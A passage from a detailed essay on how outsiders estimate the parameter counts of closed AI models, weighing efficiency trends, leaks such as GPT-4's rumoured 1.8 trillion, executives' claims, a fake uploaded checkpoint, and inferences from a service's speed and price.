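| 400 billion | 4.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 800 billion | 2.25 | 2-fold |

Erdil's factor-of-two margin covers the first three rows. Over three years, a 3.6-fold annual reduction compounds to about 48-fold, and a 12-fold annual reduction to about 1,700-fold. A forecaster who extrapolates from this pair could therefore be wrong by a factor of 35 just because of the uncertainty about one model's size.

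Even exact total parameter counts wouldn't show how much more efficient GPT-4o is than GPT-4, because running costs depend on active parameters and the two models may use different shares of their totals. GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 33% for GPT-4, so the MMLU comparison understates the improvement. Erdil thinks OpenAI probably distilled GPT-4o from a larger model, in which case some of the apparent efficiency came from compute used to train that larger model.

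*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the effects of scale and methods, measuring scale by training compute instead of model size. It first placed the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks on the same axis. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model improves. This step uses only benchmark scores, so it works just as well for closed models. It gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

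They then used the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within three Llama families, since Meta had trained the models in each family in much the same way. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for other models and see how quickly it rose. They concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

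The estimated annual gain is very uncertain. The original Llama family alone implies a fivefold gain, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The method also assumes that k is the same at every scale, so it would miss improvements that help only very large models.

This method depends on parameter counts through its compute figures. For closed models, those figures are estimates that sometimes start from a guess at the model's size. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 is equivalent to a 2.75-fold increase in training compute. If both models took the same compute to train, methods improved 2.75-fold, but if GPT-4o took a quarter as much, they improved 11-fold. An outsider who overestimates GPT-4o's active parameters fourfold, but uses the right number of training tokens, will overestimate its compute fourfold and so underestimate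 the improvement in methods by the same factor.

For some pairs of models, knowing which took more compute to train is enough to set a minimum for how much methods improved. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 corresponds to a 28-fold increase in training compute at the average k, or between 16-fold and about 100-fold with the values from individual Llama families. If GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, methods must have improved by at least that factor, whatever the models' sizes. Some of this gain requires more compute at inference, because GPT-5 reached its score by reasoning at length.

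Prices are another measure of efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the price per token of models that match GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, scored 20 percentage points higher and cost 12 cents per million tokens. For other benchmarks and levels of performance, the annual decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

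Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, argue that such figures overstate the trend. A reasoning model may cost less per token but use many more tokens, so they multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell only five- to tenfold a year among the best-value models. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which any company can offer. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left a gain of about threefold a year from better methods.

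This calculation doesn't need parameter counts, so uncertainty about the size of closed models can't distort it. But it can't show whether prices fell because models got smaller or because developers ran models of the same size more efficiently. In an earlier forum post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues separated these two causes by tracking the fewest active parameters that reached a given score and the price per parameter. They found that the fall in active parameters differed greatly between high-scoring and low-scoring models. Outsiders can't do this for closed models without first estimating their size.

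### How many copies a company could run

The effect of a very capable AI model on the economy would depend on how many copies could work at once. According to the forum post *Counting AGIs*, a handful of human-level systems would change little, while a hundred million as productive as American workers would nearly double the US workforce.

The simplest calculation uses the inference formula of 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token:

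copies = usable FLOP per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second for each copy)

Suppose a company has 10^20 usable FLOP per second and a model with 100 billion active parameters. Each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the company can process 5 × 10^8 tokens per second, enough to run 10 million copies at 50 tokens per second each. With 500 billion active parameters, it could run only 2 million, so a fivefold error in the active parameter count causes a fivefold error in the estimated number of copies.

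A fleet of this size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. One H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so 10^20 operations per second is about 3% of the fleet's theoretical peak. Usable computing power is much lower than the peak because companies also need chips for training and research, and chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

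Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made a similar calculation for GPT-5. They took 10^25 usable FLOP per day and 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. As a check, they estimated daily tokens from ChatGPT's message counts, without using the model's size, and got about 20 trillion.

Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers was harder. A person thinking at 380 words per minute uses about 240,000 tokens in a working day, but on software tasks GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what takes a person a day. Epoch AI's final estimate, which covers only tasks GPT-5 could already do, was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The figures for tokens per working day vary by a factor of 33, compared with six for the assumed model size, so a precise parameter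 count would not have narrowed the result much.

The formula also leaves out memory, which has to hold both the model and the text each copy is working on. AI 2027's forecast gives the example of a hypothetical chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 5 terabytes, and after other uses, 11 terabytes are left for the copies' texts. That's enough for 440 copies averaging 20,000 tokens each, but only 44 would fit if each worked with 200,000 tokens. Shrinking the model to 2 trillion parameters would free 4 terabytes. If each copy needed as much memory as before, this would raise the number of copies from 440 to only 600, compared with a fivefold increase by the FLOP formula.

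Running more copies at once also makes each one slower. In the same example, 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350.

AI 2027 projected that in early 2027 the leading company would use 6% of its compute to run 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model as AI researchers, each at 230 tokens per second. The projection is based on memory and bandwidth, and it looks optimistic under the FLOP formula. If the model used all its parameters for each token, the copies would need 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The 400,000 H100-equivalents set aside for them peak at 7.9 × 10^20 with 8-bit arithmetic. The company would need either 4-bit arithmetic at nearly full efficiency or a model that activates far fewer parameters per token.

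In the same projection, the company runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of 2027, because better methods have cut the model to 2 trillion parameters with no loss of ability. The forecast therefore depends on a guess about the model's future size as well as hardware.

### Comparisons with the brain

When there were few capable models to measure, forecasters looked to the human brain for a target size. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and people often compared that number with a model's parameter count. The most detailed work of this kind was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She started mainly from estimates of the brain's computing power, around 10^15 FLOP per second, and used scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train a model of comparable size.

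The main objection to comparing parameters with synapses is that nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. A synapse's behaviour changes as the brain learns, while a parameter is fixed once training ends. Engineers may also find solutions that need far more or far less computation than evolution's. The record since 2020 supports the objection. The number of parameters needed for a given score has kept falling, so any conversion rate between parameters and synapses would soon be out of date.

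Brain comparisons also give very different results when forecasters estimate how many digital workers a company could run. If each worker needs 10^15 FLOP per second, as a brain supposedly does, OpenAI's fleet in Epoch AI's calculation could run only about 100,000, roughly one seventieth of Epoch AI's own estimate.

### Forecasting without model size

Many forecasters now avoid parameter counts and instead extrapolate training compute, a capability index like the one by Ho and colleagues, or time horizons. A model's time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project's timelines now rely on this measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that uses METR's measurements to set how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods)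 an AI would need to replace a company's programmers.

These measures are closer to what forecasters want to know, and outsiders can test closed models directly. The measures also agree fairly well with each other. Ho and colleagues found that their index explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The best models gained 0.55 points a year on the index, which corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes combining benchmarks this way as a great empirical success but warns that many existing benchmarks are quickly becoming too easy.

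A forecaster who ignores model size is less able to explain a trend and predict when it will change. Progress on Ho and colleagues' index nearly doubled in speed after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. The index alone can't show whether developers achieved this with larger models, more training or longer reasoning. Larger models need more memory and eventually new hardware, while longer reasoning makes each answer slower and more expensive, so the two kinds of progress would face different limits.

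The same problem affects forecasts of cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed score fell. They attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning. Users can cut the cost of reasoning by limiting its length, but they can't make the model smaller.

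## Official figures, executives' remarks and leaks

The most direct evidence of a model's size is a figure from someone who knows it. Developers usually published that figure in their papers for GPT-3 and other models of its time. For closed models since then, most of the figures in circulation have come from podcasts, newsletters, social media posts and papers on unrelated subjects. Some of these figures may be right, but others came from people who were guessing or copying.

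### The end of disclosure

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which lists eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and gives the number of layers and width of each. Readers could check the largest figure because a conventional dense model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters outside its vocabulary table. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion. OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained the model on 300 billion tokens, so readers could calculate the training compute as about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

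OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute and training data. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. One chart compares GPT-4 with smaller models trained using far less compute, but it shows their compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI planned to share more details with third parties who could advise it on how much to publish.

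OpenAI had stopped disclosing model sizes before GPT-4, since it hadn't given one for GPT-3.5. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* nevertheless describes GPT-4 as the first OpenAI model of undisclosed size.

Developers now usually publish a model's size only if they also publish its weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Mistral and Amazon publish the sizes of their open-weight models. OpenAI and Google state the sizes of models that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss and Gemma, but not those of their leading closed models.

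Executives of the closed developers sometimes talk about size in general terms, but nobody can derive a parameter count from such remarks. According to The Decoder, soon after GPT-4's release OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to chipmakers' old race for higher clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end. His comparison fits later estimates that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4.

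### Where GPT-4's 1.8 trillion comes from

An early version of the 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 came from George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai. In June 2023 he said on the podcast Latent Space that the model was an eight-way mixture model with "220 billion in each head". Eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion. Hotz named no source and said only that he knew some rough numbers about the weights.

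Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software library PyTorch, then wrote on Twitter that he might have heard the same thing. He guessed that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it out loud, as The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported. His remark adds little support, because he confirmed only that the rumour existed, and both men may have heard it from the same people.

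On 10 July the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information from many sources, but they named none of them. Only paying subscribers could read the part on the architecture, but the GitHub user ykk648 (2023) posted a copy of the article the next day.

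According to that copy, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers. It had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and used two of them for each token. Another 55 billion parameters were for attention. OpenAI trained it with about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeated text each time.

Hotz describes eight experts of 220 billion parameters each and SemiAnalysis describes 16 of 111 billion, so their totals nearly match but their designs differ. Both accounts may come from a single original that changed in the retelling. Two experts of 111 billion make 222 billion, which is close to Hotz's figure for each "head", and his remark that the model does "16 inferences" could be a garbled version of 16 experts. If this guess is right, the two accounts are one piece of evidence.

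In March 2024 Nvidia showed a slide about training a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T", and many people took this as confirmation of the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and may well have known GPT-4's size. But Nvidia was using the slide to promote a new generation of chips, and the label doesn't include "GPT-4". The leaked figure had been public for eight months by then, so Nvidia could have picked it as a familiar example of a large model.

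### Checking the leak against itself

The SemiAnalysis account contains enough detail to test the numbers against each other:

total parameters: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 1.83 trillion

active parameters: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 280 billion

training compute: 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The leaked training compute is 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula matches it closely. The hardware figures lead to the same result. SemiAnalysis reported that training took 90 to 100 days, with the chips averaging 32% to 36% of their peak speed. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, and the middle of both ranges gives

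25,000 × 312 trillion × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The layer sizes also fit. In a conventional design like GPT-3's, attention uses about 4 × width² parameters per layer and the rest of the layer uses about 8 × width². With 120 layers and a width of 10,752, this comes to 55 billion parameters for attention and 111 billion for each expert. That width is plausible because it divides evenly into 84 blocks of 128, the block size GPT-3 used for attention.

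The account also has some small errors. It gives the compute per token as about 560 "TFLOPs", or 560 trillion operations, but 2 FLOP for each of 280 billion parameters is only 560 billion. It also puts about 130 billion parameters on each of the 16 servers that run one copy of the model, which would total over 2 trillion. These look more like writing mistakes than signs that the model described was invented.

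Checks like these can expose a false leak, but they can't prove that a leak is true. If SemiAnalysis had reported a training run of 20 days, at least one of its numbers would have been wrong, because 25,000 A100s can't perform 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 20 days even at full speed. But anyone who knows the standard formulas can invent numbers that are consistent with each other. A model with 1 trillion total parameters and 200 billion active ones, trained on 18 trillion tokens, would take the same amount of computation, so OpenAI could have trained it on the same chips in the same time.

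The matching numbers may not be independent evidence. Patel and Wong may have learned the number of chips, the length of the run and the active parameters from sources, then calculated the published number of tokens from those figures. If so, the compute check only repeats their calculation. The layer sizes have the same weakness. In a conventional design, an expert has twice as many parameters as the attention, so a writer who knows one figure can work out the other.

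Most of these checks don't test the total parameter count. Training compute would be the same whether GPT-4 had 16 experts or 160, as long as each token used two of them. Memory limits the total somewhat. At two bytes each, 1.83 trillion parameters take 3.7 terabytes, or 29 gigabytes on each of the 128 chips that supposedly ran one copy of the model. That would fit on the 40-gigabyte version of the A100, but so would a model with 2.2 trillion parameters.

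The best public figure for the original GPT-4 is still 1.8 trillion parameters, though it comes from anonymous sources and remains unconfirmed. Nobody has published an equally detailed rival account, and inventing this many consistent details would have taken some effort.

### Sizes in two Microsoft papers

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres, so when Microsoft researchers published parameter counts for those models, many readers assumed they had inside knowledge.

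*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) introduced a code-writing model with 75 million parameters and compared it with much larger systems. It listed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, at 20 billion parameters. The Decoder's article *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* treated the number as a leak. The article presumed that OpenAI had massively compressed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and asked whether OpenAI could do the same with GPT-4.

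Singh and colleagues withdrew the preprint four days after posting it. In their notice, they called the figure "inappropriately sourced conjecture" and said they had no direct knowledge of it. They had relied on a single article and left out the citation. In *Clearing up confusion*, the blogger SomeOddCodeGuy followed the link in the notice to a Forbes article from February 2023, which contrasted ChatGPT's 20 billion parameters with GPT-3's 175 billion. The article predates the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so at best the number described an earlier model.

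The Forbes article contains the same figure of 20 billion parameters, which is enough to explain how it got into the paper. The withdrawal removed the reason to think that Microsoft insiders had confirmed the figure. It doesn't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo had some other size, and it can't rule out that OpenAI had the paper withdrawn because the number was correct. Singh and colleagues still published the research at a conference that December.

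A year later, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, tested how well language models find and correct errors in clinical notes. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, gave approximate sizes for most of the models:

| Model | Size in *MEDEC* | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion | Hotz's 8 × 220 billion gives the same total |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 20 billion in *CodeFusion* |
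| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 200 billion (Erdil) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion | 400 billion (Erdil) |
| o1-preview | 300 billion | |
| o1-mini | 100 billion | |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 billion | |

In the 3 January 2025 version of their paper, Ben Abacha and colleagues say they "mined" the model sizes "from public articles only" and could not vouch for their accuracy. A footnote links to the articles, which are on blogs and AI news sites. The researchers included the sizes only to give context for the test results.

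Their results table uses the sizes as headings without repeating the warning. It lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash under the heading for models of about 100 to 300 billion parameters, though they had given no size for it. They also label GPT-4o mini with the version name "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", which belongs to the full GPT-4o. A reader who saw only a screenshot of the table could easily mistake the sizes for official data.

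The agreement with Erdil on GPT-4o is weak evidence that the figure is correct. He published his estimate in the same month as the first version of *MEDEC*, and Ben Abacha and colleagues collected their numbers from public articles, so both estimates may come from the same guesses. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two figures differ by more than a factor of two.

### Musk's figures

In April 2026 Elon Musk posted that Grok 4.20, from his company xAI, had 0.5 trillion parameters, and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus had 1 trillion and 5 trillion respectively. He also wrote that xAI was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

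Musk runs xAI and can ask its engineers how large Grok 4.20 is, so his figure is close to an official one, though he could have rounded it or described it loosely. Outsiders could check it if xAI released the weights, as it did in 2024 for its first model, Grok-1. The figures of 6 and 10 trillion are also first-hand, but they describe unfinished models. A company can abandon a training run or use a large model only to train smaller ones, so these figures don't establish the size of any product.

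Musk has no such access to Anthropic's models. He may have heard the sizes from former Anthropic employees or from suppliers, or xAI's engineers may have estimated them using the same methods as other outsiders. He also had a reason to prefer high numbers for Anthropic's models. By his figures, Grok 4.20 is half the size of Sonnet and a tenth the size of Opus, which makes xAI's model look efficient. His figures for Sonnet and Opus could still be right, but an accurate figure for Grok isn't evidence that they are.

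The figures for Claude are also vague. By April 2026 Anthropic had released several models named Opus, which may differ in size. If Musk's figure of 5 trillion is a total, and Opus has a ratio of total to active parameters between 18 and 33, like the large open models, it would have roughly 150 to 280 billion active parameters. His figure needs support from other kinds of evidence before anyone relies on it.

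### The GPT-6 Astra rumour and a fake checkpoint

OpenAI has not given a size for GPT-6 Astra, which it introduced in September 2026. A rumour that the model has 10 trillion parameters was already circulating in July. In August, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 republished an article, *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, that attributes the rumour to people posting leaks on X.

The article's wording becomes more confident as it goes on. It first says that if Astra really has 10 trillion parameters, it is more than five times as large as GPT-4. Later it drops the "if" and predicts that a model of this size will have reasoning abilities that are hard to imagine. The comparison also relies on GPT-4 having 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that is itself leaked.

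Even the unit is unclear. The article compares Astra's "10T" with an earlier OpenAI model called Spud, which it describes as "4T token". Tokens measure training data, not model size, so someone may have confused the two. The leaker whom the article mainly quotes expected Astra to come out in August, and OpenAI introduced it on 3 September. That near miss is weak evidence about the leaker's access and doesn't directly indicate the model's size. Nesov's estimate of about 10 trillion parameters for the largest models of 2026 looks independent, but it doesn't settle Astra's size either, since people who post leaks may read such forecasts.

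Leaked weights can be much better evidence than a rumour, because anyone can count the parameters, but only if the weights are genuine. In 2026 a user uploaded a repository called burner22/numbat to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and people presented it as an unfinished version of Anthropic's next Mythos model. It was a fake, as the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reported. Anyone could regenerate the repository's blocks of numbers from the file names.

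This would be impossible with real weights, which depend on the training data and the entire course of training. The faker probably used each file name to seed a random number generator. It can produce trillions of "parameters" in any arrangement the faker chooses, for little more than the cost of storing them, so the size of an uploaded file is no evidence about a real model. A much better test is to run the weights and compare the answers with those from the developer's own service.

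Kiến Thức also described several traces of unreleased models, such as a "gpt-6.2-astra" entry in the usage statistics of OpenAI's coding tool. Traces like this can reveal that a company is testing something under a new name, but they contain no information about its size.

### How to judge a claimed size

The most useful question about a new figure is how its source could know it. Employees who built the model have direct access, and a company that hosts it may know how much memory it needs. Working for such a company isn't enough, however. The two Microsoft papers were studies of code and clinical notes, and their figures for the sizes of OpenAI's models came from the web.

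A source's motive matters most when nobody can check the claim. Hotz was promoting a company that sells computers for running AI models, and he argued in the same interview that secretive companies are hiding something unimpressive. Patel and Wong sold their account to subscribers and also argued that OpenAI's design could be replicated. All three had reasons to give a striking figure, but they gained little from choosing 1.8 trillion over, say, 1.2 trillion. Musk's motive is a bigger problem because a higher figure for Opus directly makes Grok look better by comparison.

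Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, according to Kiến Thức. American securities law doesn't specifically require AI companies to disclose parameter counts, but it makes them liable for misleading investors, so a count in a prospectus would deserve far more trust than one in a post on X. A duty of confidentiality prevents officials at the EU's AI Office from publicly correcting a false leak.

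A hundred articles may repeat a figure that came from one person, so repetition adds evidence only if the sources are independent. Unusual digits can help trace a figure to its source. The 1.76 trillion that *MEDEC* gives for GPT-4 is exactly eight times 220 billion, so it probably comes from Hotz's interview, while 1.8 trillion is the rounded figure from SemiAnalysis. The 175 billion for ChatGPT is GPT-3's published size.

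A claim should also specify whether it means total or active parameters, because confusing them can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold, as with DeepSeek-V3. Using GPT-4's supposed total in the training formula gives 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold of 10^26, while using the active count gives 2.2 × 10^25, well below it.

Finally, a parameter count has to be tied to a particular version of the model. ChatGPT has run on many models, and OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times under the same name. The Decoder found that the June 2023 version generated text much faster than the original from March. Chintala had already speculated that OpenAI might have condensed GPT-4 into a smaller model to make it more efficient. If he was right, the 1.8 trillion figure no longer described the model customers were using within months of GPT-4's release.

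## Estimates from the price and speed of a model's service

Anyone with an account can measure how fast a closed model generates text and look up its price. Outsiders use these figures to estimate the model's size, because a larger model is usually slower and more expensive to run on the same chips. Unlike leaks, this evidence doesn't rely on anonymous sources, but speed and price also depend on how the provider runs the model, which outsiders rarely know.

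### How speed limits the number of active parameters

A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token the chips have to read the active parameters from memory, and the bandwidth of that memory limits how often they can do so:

active parameters ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

NVIDIA's datasheet gives the memory bandwidth of an H100 as 3.35 terabytes per second, so eight of them can read 26.8 terabytes per second. If eight H100s generate 60 tokens per second for a single user, the chips can read at most 447 gigabytes per token. The model therefore has no more than about 450 billion active parameters at one byte each, or 890 billion at half a byte. Real chips fall short of their official bandwidth. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that they sustain 75% of it, which would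 lower the one-byte limit to 335 billion.

More chips raise the limit, since 16 H100s can read twice as much per second as eight. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, also raises it. If each pass yields two tokens on average, the large model needs only 30 passes to write 60 tokens, so it could be twice as big. Erdil calculates that speculative decoding can double the speed of a large model at the same cost per token.

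The limit applies only to active parameters. The total has a separate limit, which is how much the server's memory can hold.

### Batching

Serving one user at a time would be very expensive, because the chips would spend nearly all their time reading parameters rather than doing arithmetic. Providers therefore process requests in batches, so that the chips read each parameter once and use it for every request.

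For a dense model on one chip, Erdil takes the time per token to be whichever of these is longer:

reading time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × requests ÷ FLOP per second

On an H100, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at about 300 simultaneous requests. Below that number, adding a request doesn't slow the others. Suppose a provider rents an H100 for $2 an hour and runs a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits. Reading the 16 gigabytes of weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, so each user gets about 206 tokens per second. A million tokens cost the provider $2.69 with one user and less than a cent with 300.

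Actual savings are smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost 2.6-fold. One reason is that the chips must also read separate stored data about each user's text. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil puts this data at 36 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. With more than seven users at that length, the chips spend longer reading this data than reading the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 stores a sixth as much per token, so long texts are much cheaper to process with it, even though it has over five times as many parameters.

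Batching also changes how much of a mixture-of-experts model the chips have to read. One token needs only a few experts, but tokens from different users need different ones. If each token picks its experts at random, the expected share of experts that the chips read is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b,

where b is the number of requests in the batch and s is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. For DeepSeek-V3, which chooses 8 of 256 experts in most layers, s is 32. The last column below adds the parts of the model that every token uses.

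| Requests in batch | Share of experts read | Parameters read per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 billion |
| 8 | 22% | about 160 billion |
| 32 | 64% | about 430 billion |
| 100 | 96% | about 640 billion |

On a busy service, speed depends on the total parameter count as well as the active one. In a lecture summarised in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), the chip designer Reiner Pope explains that arithmetic time depends on active parameters, while the time spent reading from memory depends on total parameters plus the users' texts.

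This can badly mislead someone who uses the single-user formula. If 16 H100s served DeepSeek-V3 to 100 users at one byte per parameter, memory bandwidth would limit each user to about 83 tokens per second. An outsider who knew the hardware and the speed would calculate an upper limit of about 640 billion active parameters. That limit would be correct, but at 17 times the real number it would be useless as an estimate.

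A provider can process requests in small batches, which make the service fast and expensive, or in large ones, which make it slow and cheap. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Debrief* that a provider can reach almost any price per token by adjusting the speed, the wait before the first token and the maximum length of text. DeepSeek sold its R1 model cheaply partly by running very large batches, at about 25 tokens per second. A price is therefore weak evidence of a model's size unless one also knows the speed of the service.

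### Modelling price and speed together

Erdil's model calculates the cheapest way to serve an AI model at each speed. Its most important addition to the formulas above is the time chips spend communicating. When several chips share a model, they have to combine their partial results about four times in every layer, and each exchange takes several microseconds even if they send little data.

In a simplified version of his model, Llama 3 70B at 16 bits would reach at most about 155 tokens per second on eight H100s and 235 on 26. On 100 chips, the maximum speed would drop to about 160, because the extra communication between chips would take more time than the faster reading saved.

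A provider that wants speed will spread a larger model over more chips, which offsets part of the extra time needed to read its parameters from memory. Erdil finds that the highest practical speed of dense models falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their parameter count. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, so the largest had 68 times as many parameters as the smallest but took only eight times as long per token.

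Because of the square-root rule, estimates that treat speed as inversely proportional to size can be wrong. Suppose one model runs at a third of another's speed. If both use the same number of chips and spend nearly all their time reading parameters from memory, the slower model has three times as many active parameters. If the provider instead chose the fastest arrangement for each model and both are dense, the slower one is nine times as large.

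The full model also covers mixture-of-experts designs, speculative decoding and the limited bandwidth between chips. To choose one speed for each model, Erdil assumed that customers pay more for faster tokens and set the strength of that preference to match market data. With H100s at $2 an hour, he got these results:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
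|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 (leaked design) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 61 | $4.53 |

Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 run at the same speed, but GPT-4 costs three and a half times as much, partly because it was modelled at 16-bit precision and the others at 8-bit. DeepSeek-V3 is slightly faster than Llama 3 70B and has almost ten times as many parameters. An estimate based only on speed would make the models in each pair about the same size, and one based only on cost would put DeepSeek-V3 close to Llama 3.1 405B, which has 11 times as many active parameters.

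Erdil's model matches real services fairly well, considering that he derived most of it from hardware specifications. But the fastest provider of Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips offered a better combination of speed and price than his model allowed, until he added speculative decoding. If Llama's size had been secret, an outsider who overlooked that technique would have concluded that it had fewer than 70 billion parameters.

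### The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known use of this method is Erdil's December 2024 essay for Epoch AI, which estimated the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, but people still estimate sizes in much the same way.

He began by comparing OpenAI's models. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Since GPT-4o was much faster and much cheaper, it was probably much smaller.

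To quantify the difference, he calculated what GPT-4's leaked design would cost to serve on H200s, a later Nvidia chip, at $3 per chip-hour. He then did the same for scaled-down versions. Only versions much smaller than GPT-4 could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second. Allowing for some profit above the chip cost, he judged that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which he rounded to 200 billion.

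The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was thinner. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought that a very well-optimised service might run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Anthropic probably wanted a profit, so Sonnet had to be considerably smaller than GPT-4. He also noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down on texts of 100,000 tokens, and settled on 400 billion parameters as a reasonable guess.

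Any error in the leaked size of GPT-4 carries over to both estimates. A bigger weakness is that both scale GPT-4 down without changing its ratio of about 6.5 total parameters to each active one. A model one-eighth the size of GPT-4 would have 35 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which came out two weeks after the essay, has nearly the same active count but three times the total. According to the 2025 model, DeepSeek-V3 could run at 116 tokens per second for $1.10 per million tokens, even on older H100s. That speed is within GPT-4o's range, and the cost is about a ninth of GPT-4o's price. So GPT-4o could have had 670 billion parameters if OpenAI had used a similar design and earned a large margin.

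The argument from long texts is also weak, because how much a model slows down on them depends heavily on how it stores data about the text. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4o was much cheaper to run than GPT-4. The total of 200 billion parameters is far less certain, and the error could well be larger than the factor of two that Erdil allowed for.

### How much speed and price vary for one model

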